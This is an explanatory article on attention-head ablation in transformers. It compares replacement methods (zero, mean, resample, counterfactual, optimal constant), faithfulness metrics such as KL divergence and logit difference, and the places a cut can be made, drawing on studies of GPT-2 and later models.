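# How faithful are attention ablations? Methods, metrics, baselines and held-out tests

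## Attention heads, ablation and faithfulness

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head's function is learned in training rather than designed, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have to work it out afterwards. One of their standard tools is ablation, in which they overwrite a head's output while the model is running, destroying the information it carried, and measure how the model's predictions change.

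Researchers turned to ablation because attention maps, which show how strongly a head attends to each word, had proved a poor guide. Early studies treated these maps as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the criticism of this practice in 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could lead to identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little. In the same year, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads one at a time from the language model BERT and found that most of its 144 heads contributed very little.

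Much of the detailed evidence since then comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 124 million parameters. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, but its heads have the same basic structure as those of far larger models.

### What a head computes

At every token position, a transformer has a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as a representation of the token. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output.

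Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this additive structure to write a head's output in a form that people can analyse. At a destination token D, the output is a sum over the source tokens S up to and including D:

$$h(x)_D = \sum_{S \le D} A_{D,S}\; W_O W_V\, x_S$$

Here $x_S$ is the residual stream at the source token and $A_{D,S}$ is the attention weight from D to S. The matrix $W_V$ compresses $x_S$ (to 64 numbers in GPT-2 small) and $W_O$ expands it back to full length. Their product is the OV matrix, and applying it to $x_S$ gives the source token's result vector. The head's output at D is the average of these result vectors, weighted by $A_{D,S}$.

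The weights come from a separate calculation:

$$A_{D,S} = \mathrm{softmax}_S\!\left(\frac{x_D^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_S}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is a score for each pair of destination and source, divided by the square root of the head's internal dimension $d_k$. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights for one destination add up to 1. With two source tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the head writes 0.88 times the first token's result vector plus 0.12 times the second's.

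The QK circuit, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it does. Elhage and colleagues justify treating them separately with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with the patterns fixed to the recorded ones. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its source vectors. The logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, were also linear in the input tokens, because the paper used toy models of at most two layers without multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and ignored normalisation. Ordinary transformers alternate attention with MLPs, which are nonlinear, so their logits are not linear in the input tokens even when the attention patterns are fixed.

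The split still matters in production models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage about "Aunt Sally" when the word "Aunt" comes up again. With frozen attention patterns they could see that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" token, but not why any head had attended to it. The QK side supplied the reason: the relevant heads were matching on, among other things, a direction in the residual stream that stands for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed that direction in the QK circuits alone, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. An explanation of a head accordingly has two halves, and it can be right about one and wrong about the other. (Many newer models also rotate the queries and keys according to token position,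 so their scores depend on positional information that is absent from the residual stream.)

The way the code combines the heads' outputs matters for ablation. An attention layer concatenates the 64-number vectors from its twelve heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to cutting the matrix into twelve blocks, multiplying each head's vector by its own block, and adding the results. However, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) notes that in GPT-2 small, any of the 768 numbers can contain something from every head after the multiplication.

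### Logits and the logit lens

After the last layer, the model normalises the final residual vector and takes its dot product with the unembedding vector of each token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). Each dot product is a token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

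Researchers can also apply a model's final step, which converts activations into next-token predictions, to earlier layers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the technique the logit lens. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, early layers often decoded to nonsense, middle layers to words of roughly the right kind, and later layers to something close to the final prediction. The post presents the lens as a partial view because activations can hold information that does not resemble a next-token prediction. The lens also works better on some models than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B where it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

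To study heads, it is useful to apply the lens to one component's output. The dot product of a head's output with the unembedding vector for "Mary" indicates how strongly the head pushes the model towards predicting "Mary".

### Direct and indirect effects in the IOI task

The most heavily studied test case in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), a task named by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Their score was the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the model preferred the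 right name 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, which they called Name Mover Heads, attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and copy it to the output. These heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test the copying, the researchers passed names through the heads' OV matrices and decoded the result. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four other heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, affect the answer largely indirectly, by altering the Name Movers' queries so that the Name Movers attend less to "John".

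The Name Movers act on the logits mainly by a direct effect and the S-Inhibition Heads mainly by an indirect one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define these terms by what the experimenter recomputes:

- For the total effect, overwrite the component's output, let every later component react, and compare the logit before and after.
- For the direct effect, overwrite the output but hold all other components at the values they had in the normal run.
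- For the indirect effect, hold the component itself at its normal value and give the later components the values they take under the ablation.

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The logit lens, applied to one component, approximates the direct effect. If an ablation replaces an output $a$ with $\tilde a$, the direct effect on the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{(\tilde a - a)\cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

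where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector and $\sigma$ is the normalisation factor, fixed at its value from the normal run.

McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of ablating every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts. The total effect includes any disruption to later layers. In most layers the two measures correlated poorly, and the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect because later layers partly made up for the loss. A small total effect is therefore poor evidence that a component was contributing nothing.

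### Two questions for an ablation

Some ablations test whether a component matters by removing it, which should hurt performance. Others test whether an explanation is right by removing everything the explanation leaves out, which should not hurt performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls these two targets "destroy performance" and "maintain performance" and applies them to circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out a task.

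Wang and colleagues ran the second kind of test on their 26 heads. They replaced the other heads' activations with averages (the choice of replacement value affects the result) and found that the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) applied the same logic inside a single head in GPT-2 small. They removed everything the head does except the behavior described in their explanation, a design known as a preserving ablation.

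An explanation can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. An explanation that names one circuit passes the "maintain" test, because the behaviour survives when everything else is deleted. But the behaviour also survives when the named circuit is deleted, because the other circuit still produces it. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit did well when they chose the heads at random but badly when they searched for the worst case, where the gap reached 3.09 out of the original 3.56.

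Some components, unlike redundant ones, work only together. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a behaviour that needs both components A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary. But restoring only A during a run on a corrupted prompt does not recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering such structures when choosing whether to corrupt or restore components, and stating whether a result shows that a component was necessary or sufficient.

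### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

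From this Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also rule out human-supplied correct answers, because an explanation should account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. An ablation can meet both conditions by comparing the model with an altered copy of itself. (The IOI logit difference does depend on knowing the right name, although its use in a faithfulness score is to compare the circuit with the full model.)

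Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so it will fail to match the model on some input. If one counterexample is enough to reject a method, every method fails. They call for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Miller and colleagues later described faithfulness as a continuum, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same position while insisting that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

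An ablation score measures only part of what the definition of faithfulness covers. It normally compares outputs, and two different computations can produce the same output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. In one set of tests in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse on new data in 13% to 24% of comparisons, depending on the method used to find the circuits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies.

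### KL divergence

The logit difference suits a task with two obvious candidate answers. Ordinary text has no such pair, and there the usual proxy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the ablation. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the clean model gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ for the probability under the ablation. Then

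$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the clean model might assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the ablated model 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Token | Clean $p$ | Ablated $q$ | $p \log(p/q)$ |
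|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.085 |

The KL divergence is about 0.085 nats. Tokens that gain probability contribute negative terms, but the total is never negative. In the same example, the logit difference between the first two tokens drops from 1.25 to 0.51. This metric would not be affected by a change in the third token's probability that kept the ratio of the first two the same. KL divergence is affected by every such change, including those unrelated to the behaviour under study.

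Swapping the two distributions changes the result, here from 0.085 to 0.092 nats. McDougall and colleagues put the clean distribution first, which weights each token by the probability the intact model gave it. They average the result over a large sample of web text.

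## What replaces the removed activation

The model still has to run after an ablation, so researchers must replace the removed activation with something. They have several options, and the choice strongly affects the result. On the IOI task, zero-ablating one component of GPT-2 small does on average 17 times as much damage as the mildest alternative.

### The replacement values

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, as Michel, Levy and Neubig did with BERT. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference dataset. The usual reason for preferring the mean, given by Kadem and Zheng, is that it is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another randomly drawn input, so later layers receive a real output of the head, but from a different text.

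Other methods keep some connection to the original input. Gaussian-noise ablation adds random noise to an activation instead of overwriting it. Counterfactual ablation replaces the activation with one from a second prompt that matches the original except in the information under study. For an IOI prompt, the second prompt can be the same sentence with different names.

Li and Janson (2024) compared these methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that damages the model least. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it can depend on the input. In the table below, $X'$ is an independent draw from the dataset and $\pi$ is the rule that turns a prompt into its counterfactual.

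| Method | Replacement for $a(x)$ | Type | What the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Total | Nothing from the head |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X')]$ | Total | The head's average output |
| Resample | $a(X')$ | Total | An output that fits another input |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(\pi(X'))]$ | Total | The average output on counterfactual prompts |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | Total | A fitted constant |
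| Gaussian noise | $a(x) + \varepsilon$ | Partial | A blurred version of the original output |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$ | Partial | Whatever the head computes from the parts that $x$ and $\pi(x)$ share |

Counterfactual ablation is the most targeted of these methods, but it needs pairs of prompts that line up token by token. Such pairs are easy to write for IOI and for the "greater-than" task, where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, and the counterfactual changes the first year to end in 01. But a researcher studying the word "not" might compare "Paris is a city" with "Paris is not a city". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so the activation for "city" would replace the activation for a different word. Li and Janson expect this alignment requirement to become a serious obstacle as researchers move from synthetic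 prompts to ordinary text.

Resample ablation has a similar weakness. It does little damage on the greater-than prompts, which all follow one template, and much more on the IOI prompts, which follow several.

Even a total ablation can leak information if implemented carelessly. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position. Because IOI prompts differ in length, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone, and so would have identified it. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also left the first position untouched, since it always holds the same padding token and its activation never varies.

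### Mean and deviation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, split a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on a given input:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$. Resample ablation also keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta(x)$ with another input's deviation.

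This gives a simple measure of how far each method moves the activation. Let $V$ be the average squared length of $\delta(x)$. Since the deviations average out to zero, the average squared distance between the original output and its replacement is

$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + V \qquad \text{mean: } V \qquad \text{resample: } 2V$$

Mean ablation moves the activation less than resample or zero ablation does, unless $\mu$ is zero or the head's output never varies. Zero ablation moves it further than resample ablation if $\|\mu\|^2$ is larger than $V$.

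For example, suppose a head raises the logit of some token by 5, 6 and 7 on three prompts. The mean is 6 and the deviations are −1, 0 and 1. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 5, 6 and 7, while mean ablation changes it by +1, 0 and −1. A researcher who looked only at the average change would get −6 from zero ablation and exactly 0 from mean ablation. (The KL divergence does not cancel out in this way because it is never negative.)

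The constant part can contribute to the model's behaviour, as a bias term does, but it carries no information about which input in the dataset the model is processing. Which part is constant also depends on the dataset. Every IOI prompt ends where a name should follow, so a head that promotes names in general would do so on all of them, and its mean over IOI prompts would preserve that effect. Over ordinary text, the same head's output would vary, and mean ablation would remove that variation.

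### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson argue that an ablation can damage a model in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input $x$ that the later layers were using. Spoofing inserts false information. The replacement may cause the model to treat $x$ like some other input, or it may conflict with information from the remaining components and produce later activations that never occurred in training.

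They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. It outputs probabilities of (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Replacing the component's value with its value from the other input makes the classifier put all its probability on the wrong answer, so the divergence is infinite. If the inputs are equally likely, resample ablation makes this replacement half the time, so its average divergence is also infinite.

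The component in this example produces the inserted value on half of all inputs, so spoofing can occur even when an activation stays within its natural range.

Ablation could avoid spoofing if the model had a value that meant "no information". Dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero, gives zero roughly this meaning, and Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately. However, retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one under study. It also tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes individual components harder to explain.

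### The optimal constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on the task without a given component. They hold the rest of the model fixed and require a replacement that carries no information about the input. Many replacements meet this condition, and each removes all of the component's information about the input, so lost information cannot explain why one does more damage than another. They attribute the excess damage to spoofing and take the least damaging replacement as the best measure of deletion.

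Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal output, $M(x, a)$ its output when the head's output is set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that compares the two, such as the KL divergence. The loss gap for a constant $a$ is its average loss over the task's inputs:

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value of $a$ that minimises $\Delta(a)$, and the optimal gap is $\Delta(a^*)$.

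No total ablation can have a smaller gap. To prove this, take any total ablation and call its replacement $A$, which may be random. Since $A$ is independent of the input, the method's gap is the average of $\Delta(a)$ over the values that $A$ takes:

$$\Delta_{\text{method}} = \mathbb{E}_A\,\Delta(A) \;\ge\; \Delta(a^*)$$

The inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than the lowest possible value. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which $A$ is constant. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt and could in principle do less damage than any constant.

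There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps. Any fitted constant can overfit, so *MIB* checks the loss on separate validation data every 50 steps and stops early if it has not improved for 150 steps. *MIB* minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the original model's predictions.

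The mean is itself the optimal constant if the model's output depends linearly on the head's output, with coefficients unrelated to that output, and the loss is squared error. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, gives an approximation for the nonlinear case. It applies to single units in feedforward networks rather than to attention heads, but it helps to explain why the mean can be a poor choice. Let $a_s$ be the unit's activation on sample $s$, and let $g_s$ and $h_s$ be the slope and curvature of the loss at that activation. If we approximate the loss by a quadratic around each $a_s$, the best constant is

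$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

When the loss is the divergence from the model's own output, as in Li and Janson's method, it is at its minimum when the activation is unchanged, so every $g_s$ is zero. The best constant is then a weighted average, with more weight on inputs where the output is more sensitive to the unit.

Suppose the activation is 0 on nine inputs, each with a curvature of 1, and 10 on a tenth input, with a curvature of 9. The mean activation is 1, but the constant that minimizes the total loss under the quadratic approximation is 5. The total loss is 450 with zero, 369 with the mean and 225 with the best constant. The same could happen with heads that matter on only a few inputs. Their mean would be close to their inactive value, so it would be a poor replacement on exactly the inputs where the heads matter.

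### Results on IOI and factual recall

Li and Janson measured the loss gap for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used counterfactual ablation as a point of comparison because they considered it the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion.

| Replacement | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
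|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal-ablation gap was about a ninth of the zero-ablation gap and a third of the mean-ablation gap. On Li and Janson's account, most of what zero and mean ablation measure is therefore spoofing. The choice of ablation also changes which components look important, as the rank correlations show. Zero ablation ranks components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, while optimal ablation comes closest to the counterfactual ranking.

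Optimal and counterfactual ablation agree less closely than expected from their correlation. For half of the components, the optimal gap was at least 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, yet the average counterfactual gap was more than eight times the average optimal gap. The other half must account for nearly all of that difference. A plausible explanation is that some of these components handle the names. A Name Mover Head given input from a counterfactual prompt copies a wrong name to the output, which is spoofing, whereas a constant can avoid favouring any name.

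A second comparison tested optimal ablation against Gaussian noise on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues (2022), corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores one component to its original activation and measures how much of the lost probability of the right answer comes back. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject by adding noise with three times the natural standard deviation. Li and Janson used optimal ablation, replacing the subject with a fitted constant. On prompts not used for fitting, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. This is consistent with noise letting some information about the subject through.

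Using the constant also showed more clearly where the information flows. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. This comparison is a little unfair, because Li and Janson fitted the constant to make the recovery as large as possible. Their results for the middle layers are more convincing, because recovery there was lower with the constant even though the fitting favoured high values. For windows of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

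They also point out that the logit lens is a form of zero ablation, since decoding the residual stream after some layer is the same as zeroing every layer that follows. Their alternative replaces only the later attention layers, each with a fitted constant, and leaves the MLPs running. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, its predictions came within 0.01 of the final output (in KL divergence) by about layer 35. The tuned lens, which uses a trained linear map instead, never got that close.

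### Does the least damaging replacement measure importance?

The proof shows that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap, but not that this gap is the head's importance. That depends on what "importance" means, and Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no fully precise definition.

Optimal ablation measures the value of a head's input-dependent information on a particular dataset, and it can miss a constant contribution altogether. If a head writes the same vector on every input in the dataset, its optimal gap is zero, because the optimal constant can be that vector. Its zero-ablation gap could still be very large if later layers rely on the vector. The optimal gap is therefore appropriate for measuring what information the head contributes, but not for testing whether the model depends on the head's output.

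When engineers prune heads to make a model smaller, they can replace each removed head's output with a constant instead of zero, because a constant adds almost no memory or computation. Asiaee shows that when a unit in a feedforward layer always takes the value $c$, its effect can be absorbed exactly into the next layer's bias, which becomes $b + cW_j$, where $W_j$ holds the unit's outgoing weights. The same is true of a head if its constant is identical at every token position, since the head's output is added to the residual stream.

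A more serious objection is that the fitted constant might itself help the model perform the task. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation could activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task, especially when several routes lead to the same answer. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because idle mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But McGrath and colleagues observed later layers compensating for ablations, which suggests that models may have such spare mechanisms. If they do, a search for the least damaging constant may well find values that activate them. The risk is probably greater when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit and fit hundreds of constants at once.

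The opposite error can also occur. If a head always conveys strong, exact information, there may be no value that hedges between inputs, in which case every constant will spoof to some extent. In the two-input classifier, the optimal gap is log 2 only if some value of the component makes the classifier output (0.5, 0.5).

A large optimal gap is strong evidence that the model depends on the head's information, since no constant could make up for its loss, but a small one shows only that the model can do without that information. Because the optimal gap is a lower bound for all total ablations, a small gap under zero ablation means the optimal gap is small too. A large gap under zero ablation is less informative, since it could come from deletion, spoofing or the loss of a constant contribution.

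### Zero and mean ablation on the same heads

Optimal ablation requires fitting, so many studies still choose between zero and mean ablation, which can lead to opposite conclusions. In a 2026 experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, an independent researcher looked for the head driving a layer 12 feature that responded to the second occurrence of a repeated phrase. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher tested on 2,000 synthetic sequences in which a pair of tokens, A B, appears and A later returns. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%.

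The researcher attributed the discrepancy to training, where head outputs were never exactly zero. A simpler possibility is that head 3 gives the feature a constant boost, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

The mean-ablation result does not show that head 3 is irrelevant, though. The researcher computed the mean over the same kind of sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 detects repetitions, its mean output will retain at least part of that signal. A mean over ordinary text would be a better test. The experiment also covered only one layer of one model, and the two methods sometimes agreed there. For example, ablating head 6 reduced a related feature by about 30% under both.

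Park and colleagues had a different difficulty with mean ablation when they tested whether heads that emerge when a model is trained to reason are responsible for its performance. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they compared five of these "reasoning heads" with five heads identified from the model as it was before that training. Mean ablation of either set lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, from about 60 to about 50. They found that mean ablation discriminated only weakly between the sets and chose zero ablation for the main experiments, arguing that a suitable average is hard to construct because mathematics prompts vary so widely in length, content and stage of reasoning.

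That is a fair criticism of the mean, but a method may also fail to separate two groups of heads because the groups matter equally. Zero ablation did not clearly show that the reasoning heads matter more, either. In the main experiments, the same model's AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 when Park and colleagues zeroed reasoning heads, and to 53.0 when they zeroed heads from the earlier model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing reasoning heads raised the score on another competition, AIME 2024, from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues interpret a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is to remove them completely.

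In other cases the methods nearly agree. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics. They zeroed random subsets of the model's 1,024 heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. They then ablated the top five with both methods and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

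| Test | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | −40.6 | −36.3 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 | −55.4 |
| General language benchmarks | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points. Mean-ablating the top five heads produced most of the effect that zeroing them did. The somewhat smaller effect is unsurprising, because Bair and colleagues had selected those heads for their effect under zeroing.

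Zero ablation and mean ablation both remove $\delta(x)$, so their results differ only because zero ablation also removes $\mu$. The results will agree if the later layers make little use of $\mu$, the head's constant part. They will also agree if removing the deviation $\delta(x)$ is already enough to make the model fail, since removing the mean as well can then do little further harm. Either explanation could fit the Llama heads. Two of the five heads cause most of the drop, and Nikankin and colleagues found earlier that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. These numbers differ from problem to problem, so a head that carries them should have a large and important deviation, and an average over many problems cannot supply the right numbers.

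Zero and mean ablation are most likely to disagree for heads whose output barely changes. Bair and colleagues found that removing some heads in the first two layers damaged many abilities at once, sometimes causing the model to repeat itself endlessly. One of these heads, in the first layer, attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens every text. The marker's representation at that point is always the same, so the head's output should be nearly constant. Zeroing that output lowered coding performance by 47 points, but mean ablation would replace it with almost exactly the same vector and should leave the model nearly unharmed. Bair and colleagues reported comparing the two methods only for the five mathematics heads.

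## Where in the attention layer the cut is made

Researchers have to decide which values to replace as well as what to replace them with. "Ablating a head" can mean removing its entire output, only its attention pattern, or only its effect on one later component. Each cut tests a different claim about the head, and a cut in the wrong place may not test any claim about it.

### The possible cuts

The most common cut removes a head's whole output. In GPT-2 small, this means overwriting the head's 64 numbers before they reach the output projection, which changes only that head's contribution.

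A narrower cut changes only the attention pattern. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, replaced a head's attention weights with uniform ones. If we number positions from zero, the token at position $i$ can attend to $i+1$ tokens, including itself, so each weight becomes

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{1}{i+1} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Making the attention weights uniform causes the head to write the plain average of the result vectors of all the tokens it can attend to. For example, weights of 0.88 and 0.12 on two tokens would both become 0.5. This removes the QK circuit's contribution and leaves the OV circuit intact.

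Garg and Beck used this cut to study how small attention-only models still give the right answer when part of the input is corrupt. They flattened the patterns of 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer at a time, and accuracy stayed close to normal on average. They conclude that recovery does not depend on any particular set of heads within a layer. However, the flattened heads still passed on an average of the context, so removing their outputs altogether might have reduced accuracy more.

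Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, remove a head's output while holding every other head's attention weights at their values from a normal run. They call this pattern-preserving ablation. It can change what later heads output but not where they attend.

Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether certain heads make a model's predictions match human reading times less well, and they got similar results with pattern-preserving and ordinary ablation. The two methods would probably give different results on the IOI task, because the S-Inhibition Heads work largely by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend. With frozen patterns, the Name Mover Heads would still attend to the right name, so ablating the S-Inhibition Heads would seem to have almost no effect.

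Other cuts target the connections between components. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, treats a transformer as a set of writers, which add vectors to the residual stream, and readers, which take it as input. The input to a reader $r$ is

$$x_r = \sum_{w \prec r} \big[\, z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde a_w \,\big]$$

The sum runs over all writers upstream of $r$. Writer $w$ contributes $a_w$ on the original prompt and $\tilde a_w$ on a counterfactual prompt, and $z_{wr}$ is 1 if the connection from $w$ to $r$ is open and 0 if it is cut.

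Several ablations are special cases of this formula:

- Cutting all of a head's outgoing connections ablates the whole head.
- Cutting only its connection to the final logits removes its direct path to the output.
- Cutting only its connection to one later component is an edge ablation.

GPT-2 small has 157 writers (the token embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 25 readers (12 attention layers, 12 MLPs and the final logits), with 2,041 connections between them. Miller and colleagues further divide a head's input into queries, keys and values. A researcher could then cut the connection from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover's queries but keep the connections to the Name Mover's keys and values.

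A path ablation goes further and isolates one complete chain of components from input to output. This is rarely practical because there are so many chains. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip attention, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers. (The terminology is confusing here, because Wang and colleagues used "path patching" for what Miller and colleagues call edge ablation.)

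Any of these cuts can also be limited to selected token positions. A head runs at every position, but an explanation may concern just one of them. For example, the explanation of the Name Movers concerns the end of the sentence, where they copy the name.

### A cut after the output projection

Huang found a mistake in the code of an existing head-ablation experiment. The code attached a hook, a function that intercepts a module's numbers while the model runs, to the whole attention module and zeroed a 64-number slice of the module's output. By that point the output projection had already mixed the heads together.

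A layer with two heads and a two-channel residual stream shows what goes wrong. Suppose each head produces a single number, 2 for head 1 and 1 for head 2. Each column of the output projection then holds what one head writes per unit of output:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 6\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{head 1}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{head 2}} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\ 7\end{pmatrix}$$

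| Intervention | Layer output | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 7) | Nothing |
| Zero head 1 before the projection | (2, 1) | (2, 6), all of head 1 |
| Zero channel 1 after the projection | (0, 7) | (4, 0), half from each head |

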